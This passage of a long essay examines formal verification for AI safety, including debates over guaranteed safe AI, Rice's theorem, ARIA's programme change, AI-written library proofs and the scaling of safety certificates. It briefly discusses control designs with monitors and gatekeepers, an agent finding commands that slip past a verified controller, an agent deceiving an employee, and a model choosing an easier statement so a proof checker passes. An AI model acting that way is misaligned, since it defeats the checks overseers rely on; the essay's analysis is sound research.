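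Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes, but agrees that this works only if the hardware can be trusted. As a remedy, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a device that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This could replace many inspections, but the claim that nobody can open the device undetected is itself a claim about a physical object.

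### Hatfield-Dodds: the problem moves, and the replacement loses

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to overclaiming about formal methods, not to the methods themselves. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. He sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. In his view, a world model and a verifier only move the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

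He also considers the networks themselves far too large to verify, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Another difficulty is that computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the real system.

Omohundro replies that rounding can be handled by tracking an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, though he also gives an example where this goes wrong. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's in x − x as independent, so it returns the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0. Over the many steps of a large network, such errors can grow until the bound is useless. Better methods keep track of how the values are related, but they require more computation. Omohundro concedes that this kind of verification is unlikely to be practical for the networks behind today's language models. He would leave the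 network unverified and let it act only through programs or plans that come with a proof.

The query method from the first section avoids this objection, but covering every reachable state is much harder for an agent that reads email than for a blood bank.

Some advocates would use AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the software but thinks replacing general AI with it would be uncompetitive. He thinks people should use ordinary programs where they match machine learning, but learned systems will still do some tasks better, and the risk from those systems will remain. He also doesn't think developers can keep AI as a mere tool, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, carries out that action, and asks again.

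Omohundro answers that an AI could solve any problem people want solved by accepting only formal problem statements and returning solutions with proofs. This is plausible for designing a chip, but it is harder to see how someone would formally state the problem of handling a difficult customer. Dalrymple's 5% target for the economic value of restricted AI also suggests he expected a large loss of value.

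Hatfield-Dodds restated his position in 2025, after Ammann's reply. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's own list of suitable domains gives this complaint some force. Ammann answers that securing grids, software and other infrastructure would reduce the damage a dangerous AI could do. That is a reason to fund the work, but it would not verify the AI itself.

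### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and argue that any such proof is mathematically impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reaches a similar conclusion from several limits in logic and computation.

The central result is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

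To see why, take the property "eventually does harm" and suppose an algorithm could always detect it. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the algorithm could tell whether any harmless program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints a zero and stops is obviously harmless. A verifier can also return "unknown", and a cautious operator can refuse to run any program that hasn't been proved safe. This approach never approves a harmful program, but it rejects some safe ones.

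Programmers can make those rejections rare by writing code with proof in mind. For example, it is easy to prove that a loop ends if it counts down from 100 and stops at zero. Quinn Dougherty, a formal-methods researcher, observes in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) that much real code is simple enough for standard proof techniques. A program that crashes only if a famous conjecture in number theory is false would be hard to verify, but it would also be badly written. Omohundro makes the same point about AI, saying that the aim is to design systems that people can verify rather than to verify arbitrary systems.

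The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with N possible states either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever, so in principle one can always find out which. Verifying a fixed policy in a finite MDP only requires solving a set of linear equations, as in the four-state example. An agent that writes and runs its own programs reintroduces arbitrary code, but the question becomes decidable again if those programs have limited memory and running time.

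Verifying a finite system can still be infeasible. A machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The question is then how much computation verification would take, which can't be settled by an impossibility theorem.

Haider uses a different standard, complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A probabilistic guarantee requires neither. Nobody can predict whether a given run of the careful policy will crash, but the probability of a crash is exact within the model. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that if the popular reading of Alfonseca and colleagues were correct, it would also rule out formal verification in general, which is a well-established field.

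### Evidence that would change the picture

The blood-bank and taxi results refute the claim that no proof is possible if it is meant to cover every learned policy. To defend the claim for general agents, a critic would need a new theorem, far stronger than Rice's theorem, showing that every agent above some level of ability lacks a useful safety proof, even when its designers choose its structure and limit its memory.

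The claim that verification takes too much computation is better supported. A useful bound on a large learned agent would count against it, if the computation required grew slowly with the size of the agent and its environment. In the clearest recent change of mind, Dougherty, who ran a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, now calls proving the learned component itself a "nonstarter". Dougherty's reason comes from *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 paper by Jason Gross and colleagues (not the Gross of COOL-MC), which proved properties of very small language-model-style networks on a toy problem. The computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight. This growth is mild compared with state explosion, but Dougherty judged that the computation would be prohibitive for a modern network. By the end of 2025 the newsletter had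 been renamed *Can we secure AI with formal methods* and focused more explicitly on security.

Verifying ordinary software and hardware, by contrast, has become less expensive. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one specialist working with AI verified a whole system down to the chip in five weeks. This weakens the cost argument where people design code to be provable, but does little to weaken it for a trained network.

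Evidence against the claim that proofs concern the wrong thing would have to come from use, not from making proofs easier to produce. Someone would have to state a bound in advance for a physical system, and the failures would have to stay within it for years, including when people try to cause them. Experience in cryptography suggests that this will be slow. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 project list by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, someone with a background in cryptography recalled that cryptographers took decades to define and refine concepts that seem much simpler.

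One item on that list is a mechanical lock proven impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that this would fail, which makes sense only if he was at least 91% confident. He wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design and built at least three locks to it. If the locks exist, experts who know the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. A lock that survived would be evidence against Dickson's general claim, since a proof about a physical object would have held up against skilled attackers. If nobody builds one, that would be weaker evidence for Dickson's claim, because it may only mean that nobody tried.

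## The case for proving parts of the system and leaving the agent unproved

Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro disagree about general agents, but both want more verified software. Some researchers would concentrate on that, at least for now, by proving properties of what an agent produces or acts through, such as the code it writes, the computer it runs on and the controllers that carry out its commands. They would make no claim about what the agent is thinking or what it will try to do.

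*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) outlines this approach. It lists research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. One priority is compositional verification, which means building a system from smaller parts that each have a proof, starting with the hardware and working upward. Even if the guarantees cover only some of the parts, people have less to control actively. The document suggests proofs about code that AI writes, the scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools), and the measures that contain the model. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier models themselves.

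Proofs about separate parts of a system can be combined when one proof guarantees what another assumes. For example, if a proof about an operating system guarantees that no program can change another program's memory, a proof about a flight controller on the same computer can assume that other programs won't change the controller's memory. An agent comes with no guarantee, so a proof about any part that receives its output has to treat the agent's choices as nondeterministic and hold for every possible output.

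Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were on the committee that planned the document, and all three had signed the proposal for guaranteed safe AI a year earlier. Proving parts of the system is therefore more the portion of that proposal that already works than a rival to it.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved in the same direction. It originally planned a machine-learning track, in which a dedicated team would develop the AI for the gatekeeper, but ARIA cancelled the track in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already told colleagues that he would more likely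 than not have selected no team.

By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme and had rewritten its thesis. Ammann moved the £18 million for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It starts with cybersecurity and may extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

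Dalrymple argued for starting with software partly because it is quick to test, and the programme needs results sooner if AI is going to change society sooner than he had thought. Verified software is also needed because power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to send signals over dedicated wires, now often use the internet, while AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect such connections.

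Ammann also cited HACMS as a precedent. About a decade ago, this programme of the US defence research agency DARPA put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. He said the verified components held up under sustained attack by people hired to break them. This is better evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for anything the proofs had left out.

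ARIA changed course because AI had improved faster than planned and for a political reason, not because it had discovered that learned policies cannot be verified. The programme still hopes to verify some neural networks, such as one that controls a power grid, using neural certificates (certificates that are themselves trained networks). But it has stopped preparing for a world in which general AI works only behind gatekeepers. A verified firewall would be useful, but its success or failure would be little evidence of whether that original plan could have worked.

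### The proofs about 123 libraries

The new plan depends on proofs becoming much cheaper. Few organisations could afford a traditional proof like the one for seL4, which *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the aim as proving security properties of existing software, in the compiled code that the machine executes. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The work went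 roughly like this:

1. Take a fuzz test that programmers have already written for the library.
2. Convert it automatically into a formal specification, which requires the program to behave properly on every input and not just on the ones a fuzzer happens to try.
3. Have Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a proof about the compiled program.
4. Check the proof with Rocq, a long-established proof assistant.

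The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers put in the code). It holds for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 separate starting points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their length at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so proofs have not become any shorter relative to the code since seL4, although people no longer have to write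 them.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz tests its libraries continuously, so the missed bugs illustrate the difference between trying many inputs and covering all of them.

The guarantee has several limits. It covers only the chosen entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches may still crash. It relies on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that is simpler to model than the x86 processors in most servers. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing also satisfies the property. Claude did prove the stronger property that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format. This was possible because engineers had written the standard long before.

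The limit to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program on an x86 processor. Experts produced the proof with the help of frontier models. It is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. AI can also write new software together with its proof, as ten agents did for another version of zlib, according to *Who Watches the Watchers*.

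Even larger examples come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

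Jason Gross worked on the library proofs, and his earlier paper *Compact Proofs* dealt with very small networks. The proofs about ordinary code now cover programs that millions of people use, but no comparable proofs exist for a frontier model.

### What cheap proof changes for a policy

An AI that could instantly find any proof that exists would help with finding the certificate, which is one part of computing a policy's failure probability. In the four-state example, the certificate was a single number for A and B, but a larger task needs a suitable function over a vast number of states. AI can search for that function, and the checker rejects its mistakes, which is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models.

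The other parts stay as hard as before. In the library work, the environment was a computer, and processor designers publish exactly what each instruction does. Programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and nobody disputes that a crash is bad. An agent that answers a company's email has no such manual for its environment and no agreed list of harms.

The property of the libraries also contains no probabilities, whereas a policy's failure probability is calculated from the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. In the four-state example, the careful policy passes only if the careful action crashes with probability below about 0.0142 (with the chance of returning to A fixed at 0.29). The model gives 0.01. Even if that figure is right, showing with 95% confidence that the true value is under the limit would take more than 2,000 real attempts. A better prover would not reduce that number,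 because it can only work out what follows from the results of those attempts.

A better prover also cannot help with an unsafe policy such as the fast one, because no valid certificate exists. The failed search may still be useful, since it can point to the states that cause the problem, much as failed proofs can lead programmers to bugs. But while a programmer can change a few lines and leave the rest of a program alone, retraining can change what a network does anywhere, as the corrections in the taxi experiment did.

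A proof can also establish the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. This happened in a field where statements are unusually precise. Anthropic guarded against this error for Fermat's Last Theorem by running a program that compared the statement with the one in Lean's main public library of mathematics. This check works when people have already agreed on a formal statement, but no library holds an agreed statement of what an agent must not do to its users.

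Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on proof tasks, and argues that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests because the model has to show that its code is right in every case. This is true if people fix the statement to be proved beforehand, but a model that also writes the statement can satisfy the checker by choosing something easier to prove.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who sell verification, have noticed the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, they describe how the head of Anthropic's coding tool asked Claude to formalise the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck is now in specifying and modelling the system and choosing the assumptions. Ammann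 agrees, so part of ARIA's money goes to tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

### What verified parts can and cannot stop

The obvious objection is that verified software is no substitute for a safe agent. A mail program with a perfect proof will deliver a fraudulent message as reliably as an honest one. Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition applies here too, since people will keep using learned systems for whatever ordinary code does less well. In an example from Song and colleagues, a physicist who discovered a method for steering rockets could write a program for it, but could not write one for how they recognise their own mother. If an agent's most useful skills are like recognising one's mother, replacing the agent with verified code would lose them.

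Supporters can answer that the parts limit what an unsafe agent can do. If the agent in the four-state example acts through a motor controller that has no fast setting in B, the crash probability is 0.014 whichever network is used, even one trained to crash. Establishing this doesn't require querying the network, so the network's size and goals don't matter. The agent does finish more slowly, because it now needs about 1.4 attempts on average, compared with 1.05 when it goes fast.

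That bound depends on the controller's software. If a bug lets some command get around the restriction, the worst case returns to 0.053, and a capable agent may be very good at finding such commands. A proof that covers every input is most useful here, because tests show only that the commands someone thought of are harmless, and an agent may think of others.

Ammann describes a less restrictive arrangement with a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The proof covers the three together, so the main controller can be an unverified network, provided that the monitor switches to the backup in time.

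For an agent with many ways to act, the total risk breaks down like this:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm through a flaw in a verified part) + P(harm by any other route)

A proof reduces the first term to zero, as far as its assumptions hold, but it does not reduce the second and may even increase it. For example, if an agent has a 3% chance of doing harm by breaking into a server and a 1% chance of doing it by deceiving an employee, securing the server could reduce the total to 1%. But an agent pursuing the same result may deceive the employee instead, and the total could stay as high as 4%. A proof therefore helps most where the alternatives are also difficult, or where the harm can only happen through one piece of equipment. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser is an attractive candidate for proof.

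It is unclear how much of the world's software could have such proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the safer investment, and recommends definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified version. It also recommends other defences for larger systems and shorter deadlines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field and expects engineers to build future systems around verifiable components. But he says that hearing that a system is formally verified doesn't give him much confidence in it, because such systems can still have bugs. How much assurance a buyer gets depends largely on which property was proved, which the word "verified" doesn't specify.

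### What ARIA still needs from AI

Proving only parts of the system avoids any claim about whether the unproved agent is trustworthy, but it avoids such claims less fully for the AI that does the proving. The first open question Ammann lists is how much help the programme can get from AI agents, which still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker removes the need to trust these agents with proofs, but not with the models and specifications they will also help draft. ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

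Ammann is also unsure how fast the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other engineering, and whether that will justify another round of funding in 2027, the programme's last year. After that, somebody has to maintain the tools. Companies and regulators would also have to accept other people's proofs, and they would need good reason to believe that each proof applies to the system in front of them. Dickson raised this question about the machine on the bench.

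## How large a system can be checked

Size is the most basic reason for proving only parts of a system. The query method from the first section has to visit every state that the policy can reach, and each new variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states, and an eleventh raises that to a hundred billion.

Since the time to solve the equations grows polynomially with the number of states, it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

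The state in the obstacle-dodging task has six coordinates, two for the agent and two for each of the two obstacles. Each coordinate has ten possible values, which gives the million states that the trained policy could reach. Each additional obstacle would multiply the number of states by 100. At the speed of the original 52-minute build, a third obstacle would raise the time to about three and a half days, and a fourth to about a year.

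Memory is also a problem. Gross and Spieker checked a smaller version of this task with 16 GB of memory. That version had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, or about 57 per state. If each transition takes 16 bytes, ten billion states with 57 transitions each would need about 9 terabytes.

Most of the verification time goes into building the chain rather than solving it. Gross and Spieker's largest model, a simplified version of Crazy Climber, has 40,960 states. Verifying the trained policy took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it for construction, while building and solving the whole model without a policy took 0.4 seconds. Faster policy queries would therefore help, and several computers could share the work. But a thousandfold speed-up would allow only three more variables with ten values each.

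The obstacle task and the blood bank's full MDP are much larger than Crazy Climber, but a million states is still only six variables with ten values each, or about twenty yes-or-no variables. PRISM and Storm can also store a model as a decision diagram, which keeps one copy of each repeated pattern. This lets them handle very regular models with far more states than a computer could list one by one. However, a trained network's choices tend to break up such patterns.

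A continuous variable, such as speed, has infinitely many values, so even a system with only one such variable has too many states to list. Researchers have to group the states, find a certificate that covers them all, or split the problem into smaller ones.

### Grouping states into regions

Bacci and Parker group states into regions to verify policies that choose their actions at random. The probability of an action can vary within a region. For example, the network may push a pendulum left with probability 0.4 in one part of the region and 0.6 in another. Their abstraction, an interval MDP, records the whole range of probabilities for each action. The model checker then computes the risk using the worst probabilities in each range, which gives a sound upper bound because the true probabilities lie within those ranges.

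In the four-state example, a policy that goes fast in B exactly half the time crashes with probability 0.036. If the verifier is given only a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of going fast, it has to assume 0.6, and the upper bound on the crash probability rises to 0.040. If it is given no range, the bound is 0.053, the same as for a policy that always goes fast.

To keep the ranges narrow, Bacci and Parker's program splits a region again and again until the range for every action is below a chosen width. They tested it on three tasks:

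| Task | Variables | Steps covered | Regions in the model | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 2 | 20 | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Avoid hitting the car in front | 4 | 7 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balance a pendulum | 2 | 6 | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

The computer had 64 GB of memory and a three-hour time limit, and the numbers of steps are typically the most it could cover in that time. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The environments were also simpler than most of those in the first section, because all the randomness came from the policy.

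The bound depends heavily on the shape and size of the regions. For the bouncing ball, octagons gave a bound of 0, while rectangles gave 0.63 in about the same time. Both bounds are correct, but the second is too loose to be useful. In the car task, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62. A high bound may therefore result from regions that are too coarse rather than from a dangerous policy.

Smaller regions give better bounds, but halving their width in every direction multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions, 16 in four and 1,024 in ten. Each additional step in a run also adds regions. A guarantee for seven steps of driving is a reasonable test of the method, but it covers far less than a full journey.

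### Certificates

A certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps. Its general form is a function V over the states that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative
- V is at most 1 at the start
- V is at least 1/q in every unsafe state
- V does not rise on average from one step to the next

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Multiplying the values in the careful policy's certificate by 50 puts it in this form, with q = 0.02. V is then 1 in A and B, 50 in the crash state and 0 at the goal.

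These conditions imply that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most q. To see why, imagine a large number of runs, and freeze each one if it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all the runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. Let p be the share of runs that have become unsafe by some later time. They contribute at least p × 1/q to the average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero, so

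p × 1/q ≤ 1, and therefore p ≤ q.

This holds at every time, so it also bounds the probability that the run ever becomes unsafe. If V must also fall by at least some fixed amount at each step until the agent reaches its goal, the same kind of certificate proves that the agent gets there safely with probability at least 1 − q.

A checker can test the last condition state by state in a finite model, but in a continuous one it has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many tests. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, divide the space into cells, test the centre of each one, and compute a limit K on how quickly the test result can change between nearby states. If V falls on average at the centre by more than K times the cell width, it must also fall on average everywhere else in the cell.

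The number of cells to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 100^d cells in d dimensions, which is 10,000 in two dimensions, a million in three and ten billion in five. A computer that tested a billion cells a second would finish the five-dimensional grid in ten seconds but would need about 3,000 years for a ten-dimensional one.

Stricter guarantees require smaller cells. To prove a risk of at most one in a million, V has to rise from 1 at the start to 1,000,000 at the edge of the unsafe region, so it must be steep somewhere. That steepness makes K large, which forces the cells to be small. Badings and colleagues reduce this problem by working with the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

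With this change and better estimates of K, they proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on four two-dimensional tasks, in less than three minutes on average. On one of these tasks, a pendulum, the procedure without these improvements proved 80% in 12 minutes but could not reliably prove 90% within half an hour. Two three-dimensional tasks took between five and nine minutes, though the highest bound proved for one of them was 99.99%. In four dimensions, only five of ten runs succeeded within 90 minutes.

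The policy network matters more here than in the query method. K depends on how sharply the network's output can change. Computing this exactly is intractable, so the verifier uses an upper bound. For most of their tests, Badings and colleagues trained the policies to avoid sharp changes. Their program also keeps adjusting the policy while it searches for a certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted policy and not necessarily to the original.

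### How far certificates have got

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, measured how the cost grows with dimension. They train the certificate on worst-case bounds over whole cells, so it is valid as soon as the training error reaches zero. Their program splits the cells where the conditions fail and merges neighbouring cells where they hold comfortably. They ran it on a synthetic system that keeps the same structure as they add dimensions, and required a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely:

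| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

In five dimensions, the program uses far fewer cells than the ten billion in a uniform grid. It also does much better than an earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, which ran out of memory in three dimensions with 434,186 cells. But each added dimension makes the program about 20 times slower on average. If that rate continued, six dimensions would take almost a month and ten about 12,000 years.

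Real dynamics are harder to verify than this synthetic system. Kong and colleagues also trained a neural controller together with its certificate for NASA's XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft, as it moves from near-hover to forward flight. The model has only three dimensions, but the program needed 167,411 cells and 23 hours. The guarantee was again 95%, although every simulated flight succeeded.

They reached ten dimensions in about a minute and a half by sampling states instead of covering them all, but the guarantee leaves out a small region where the certificate may fail. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, also presents sampling as a way to meet an "acute need for scalable solutions".

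Other researchers avoid the grid by restricting the certificate V to a particular form, such as a polynomial. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 1 equals (x − 1)², so it is nonnegative for every x. A solver can try to write each condition on a polynomial certificate in terms of sums of squares. If it succeeds, it has proved the condition for every state at once.

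This method also needs more computation as the number of variables grows, but the increase is slower than with a grid. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 70 terms in four variables, 495 in eight and about 4.6 million in a hundred. The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of terms, so going from four variables to eight multiplies it by about 350. The same change multiplies the number of cells in a uniform grid with 100 cells per axis by 100 million. Going from eight variables to a hundred would still multiply the computation for the polynomial method by about 800 billion.

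*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) addresses another obstacle to scaling, the length of the run. Using a separate polynomial for each step gives tighter bounds than using a single one for all steps. But if a solver looks for all the polynomials together, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, so 100 steps take almost 800 times as much computation as ten. Mazouz and colleagues solve for one polynomial at a time. This can weaken the final bound, because the solver chooses each polynomial without accounting for the ones it has yet to find. To compensate, they use simulated runs to estimate which states are most important.

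They tested this on nonlinear systems with one to eight dimensions, and it gave bounds competitive with those of the slower method. Eight dimensions is more than Kong and colleagues covered without sampling, but the problems are not directly comparable. The polynomial method assumes that the environment's equations are polynomials or have close enough polynomial approximations. It also produces the controller as part of the same optimisation, whereas the aim for advanced agents is usually to verify an existing network.

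Two other papers from 2026 could lead to results for larger systems. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, the training program passes whole sets of states through the network using matrix multiplications, so the amount of computation grows only polynomially. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on most benchmarks, particularly in high dimensions. Training can still fail, because worst-case bounds over large sets are often too loose for the training error to reach zero.

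In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) derive a certificate from the value function, which reinforcement learning already estimates. This function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step once it reaches a goal and stays there, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a quantity that falls as the agent approaches the goal. Abate and colleagues prove that value functions can provide certificates for a wide class of requirements, including in continuous environments.

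If training could supply certificates for large tasks, it would remove the difficult step of searching for them. So far the experiments cover only a small grid world, where the researchers could compute the value function exactly and confirm the results with PRISM. A network trained on a large task would only approximate the value function, and a verifier would still have to check that the certificate decreases wherever it is required to. The theorems also apply to policies that meet a requirement with probability 1, so they do not directly give a probability bound such as 0.02.

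### Splitting the problem up

If a system has ten components with two variables each, a grid for the whole system with 100 cells per axis has 10⁴⁰ cells. Separate grids for the components have 100,000 cells in total. Compositional verification is attractive because it can use these smaller grids, but the separate proofs have to combine into a proof about the whole system.

One can divide a task into consecutive stages. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to cross a square with nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed its movements. A single policy for the whole route occasionally hit a wall, and the program could not prove any bound for it. The researchers then trained separate policies for moving from room to room, each with its own certificate. Each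 guarantee holds from any starting point in a small area in the middle of a room, so the next policy can take over wherever the last one stops in that area.

The program found a route with three policies, which had guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. The guarantee for the whole route is their product, about 33%. None of the simulated runs shown in the paper hit a wall, so the true probability is probably much higher, but a certificate has to allow for errors in all three parts.

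This multiplication weakens the overall guarantee for long tasks. A hundred stages guaranteed at 99% each give only 37% overall. Stronger guarantees for individual stages would solve much of this problem, since a thousand stages at 99.9999% each still give 99.9%. Žikelić and colleagues also derive a stronger bound from the same certificate. If V falls by at least 1% on average at each step, and the agent needs at least 200 steps to reach an unsafe state from the start, the bound on the risk is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In their example, this raises a guarantee of 99% to almost 99.87%.

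Dividing a task by time leaves the number of dimensions unchanged, and the nine-room task has only two. Reducing that number requires dividing the system into components that run side by side. The ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for doing this. As with the operating system and the flight controller in the previous section, one component's proof can assume what another's guarantees, but here two components can each depend on the other. For example, a battery may keep its voltage within a safe range as long as the motor draws less than 5 amps, while the motor draws less than 5 amps as long as the voltage stays in that range.

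This works, despite looking circular, if each component's output depends only on its current state. Suppose both components start in safe states. Their outputs then meet their guarantees, so each receives the input it assumes, and both are still safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Each proof needs only one component's variables and the range of inputs that component may receive.

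Capucci and Myers's work is theoretical, and they leave practical tools for later. Their basic rule also covers only conditions that either hold or fail, not conditions that hold with some probability. One could add up the risks. If each of ten components breaks its guarantee with probability at most 0.001, the probability that at least one does is at most 0.01. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves the related result that certificates for several separate targets combine into a single certificate for all of them. This could join a proof that a robot stays safe to a proof that it reaches its destination.

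Composition works best when the components affect one another in only a few simple ways. Engineers can design a battery and a motor to interact this way. A language-model agent is harder to divide, because a single network processes the user's request, the contents of web pages and the results of its earlier actions together. Splitting up the software around the network would still leave it as one component with a very large input. The people the agent deals with are also part of the system, and their behavior isn't guaranteed.

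### From eight dimensions to a screen

An agent that operates a computer may see a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is about 6.2 million dimensions, compared with the eight that Mazouz and colleagues reached. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

The comparison with pixels may overstate the gap, because the pixels on a screen do not vary independently and a verifier needs to cover only the states that can occur in the world model. If a robot's surroundings have four variables and a known formula turns them into a camera image, the robot's action is a function of four variables, even though its network takes a million pixels as input. Gross and Spieker's Crazy Climber policy takes images as input, but its chain has only 40,960 states.

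That number is small because someone first rewrote the game as a simple PRISM model, in which each pixel has only a few possible values. The PRISM version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, also has fewer pixels than the original, and its chain has 496 states. The original games' console had 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different values. Most would never occur in play, but nobody could check even a tiny fraction of them. A modern computer has billions of bytes, and an agent that uses the internet also depends on the contents of other people's computers, so even listing the variables is hard.

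Text is also difficult for methods that use cells, because one test can cover a whole cell only if nearby states lead to similar results. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and there is no obvious way to arrange sentences so that neighbours always lead to similar actions.

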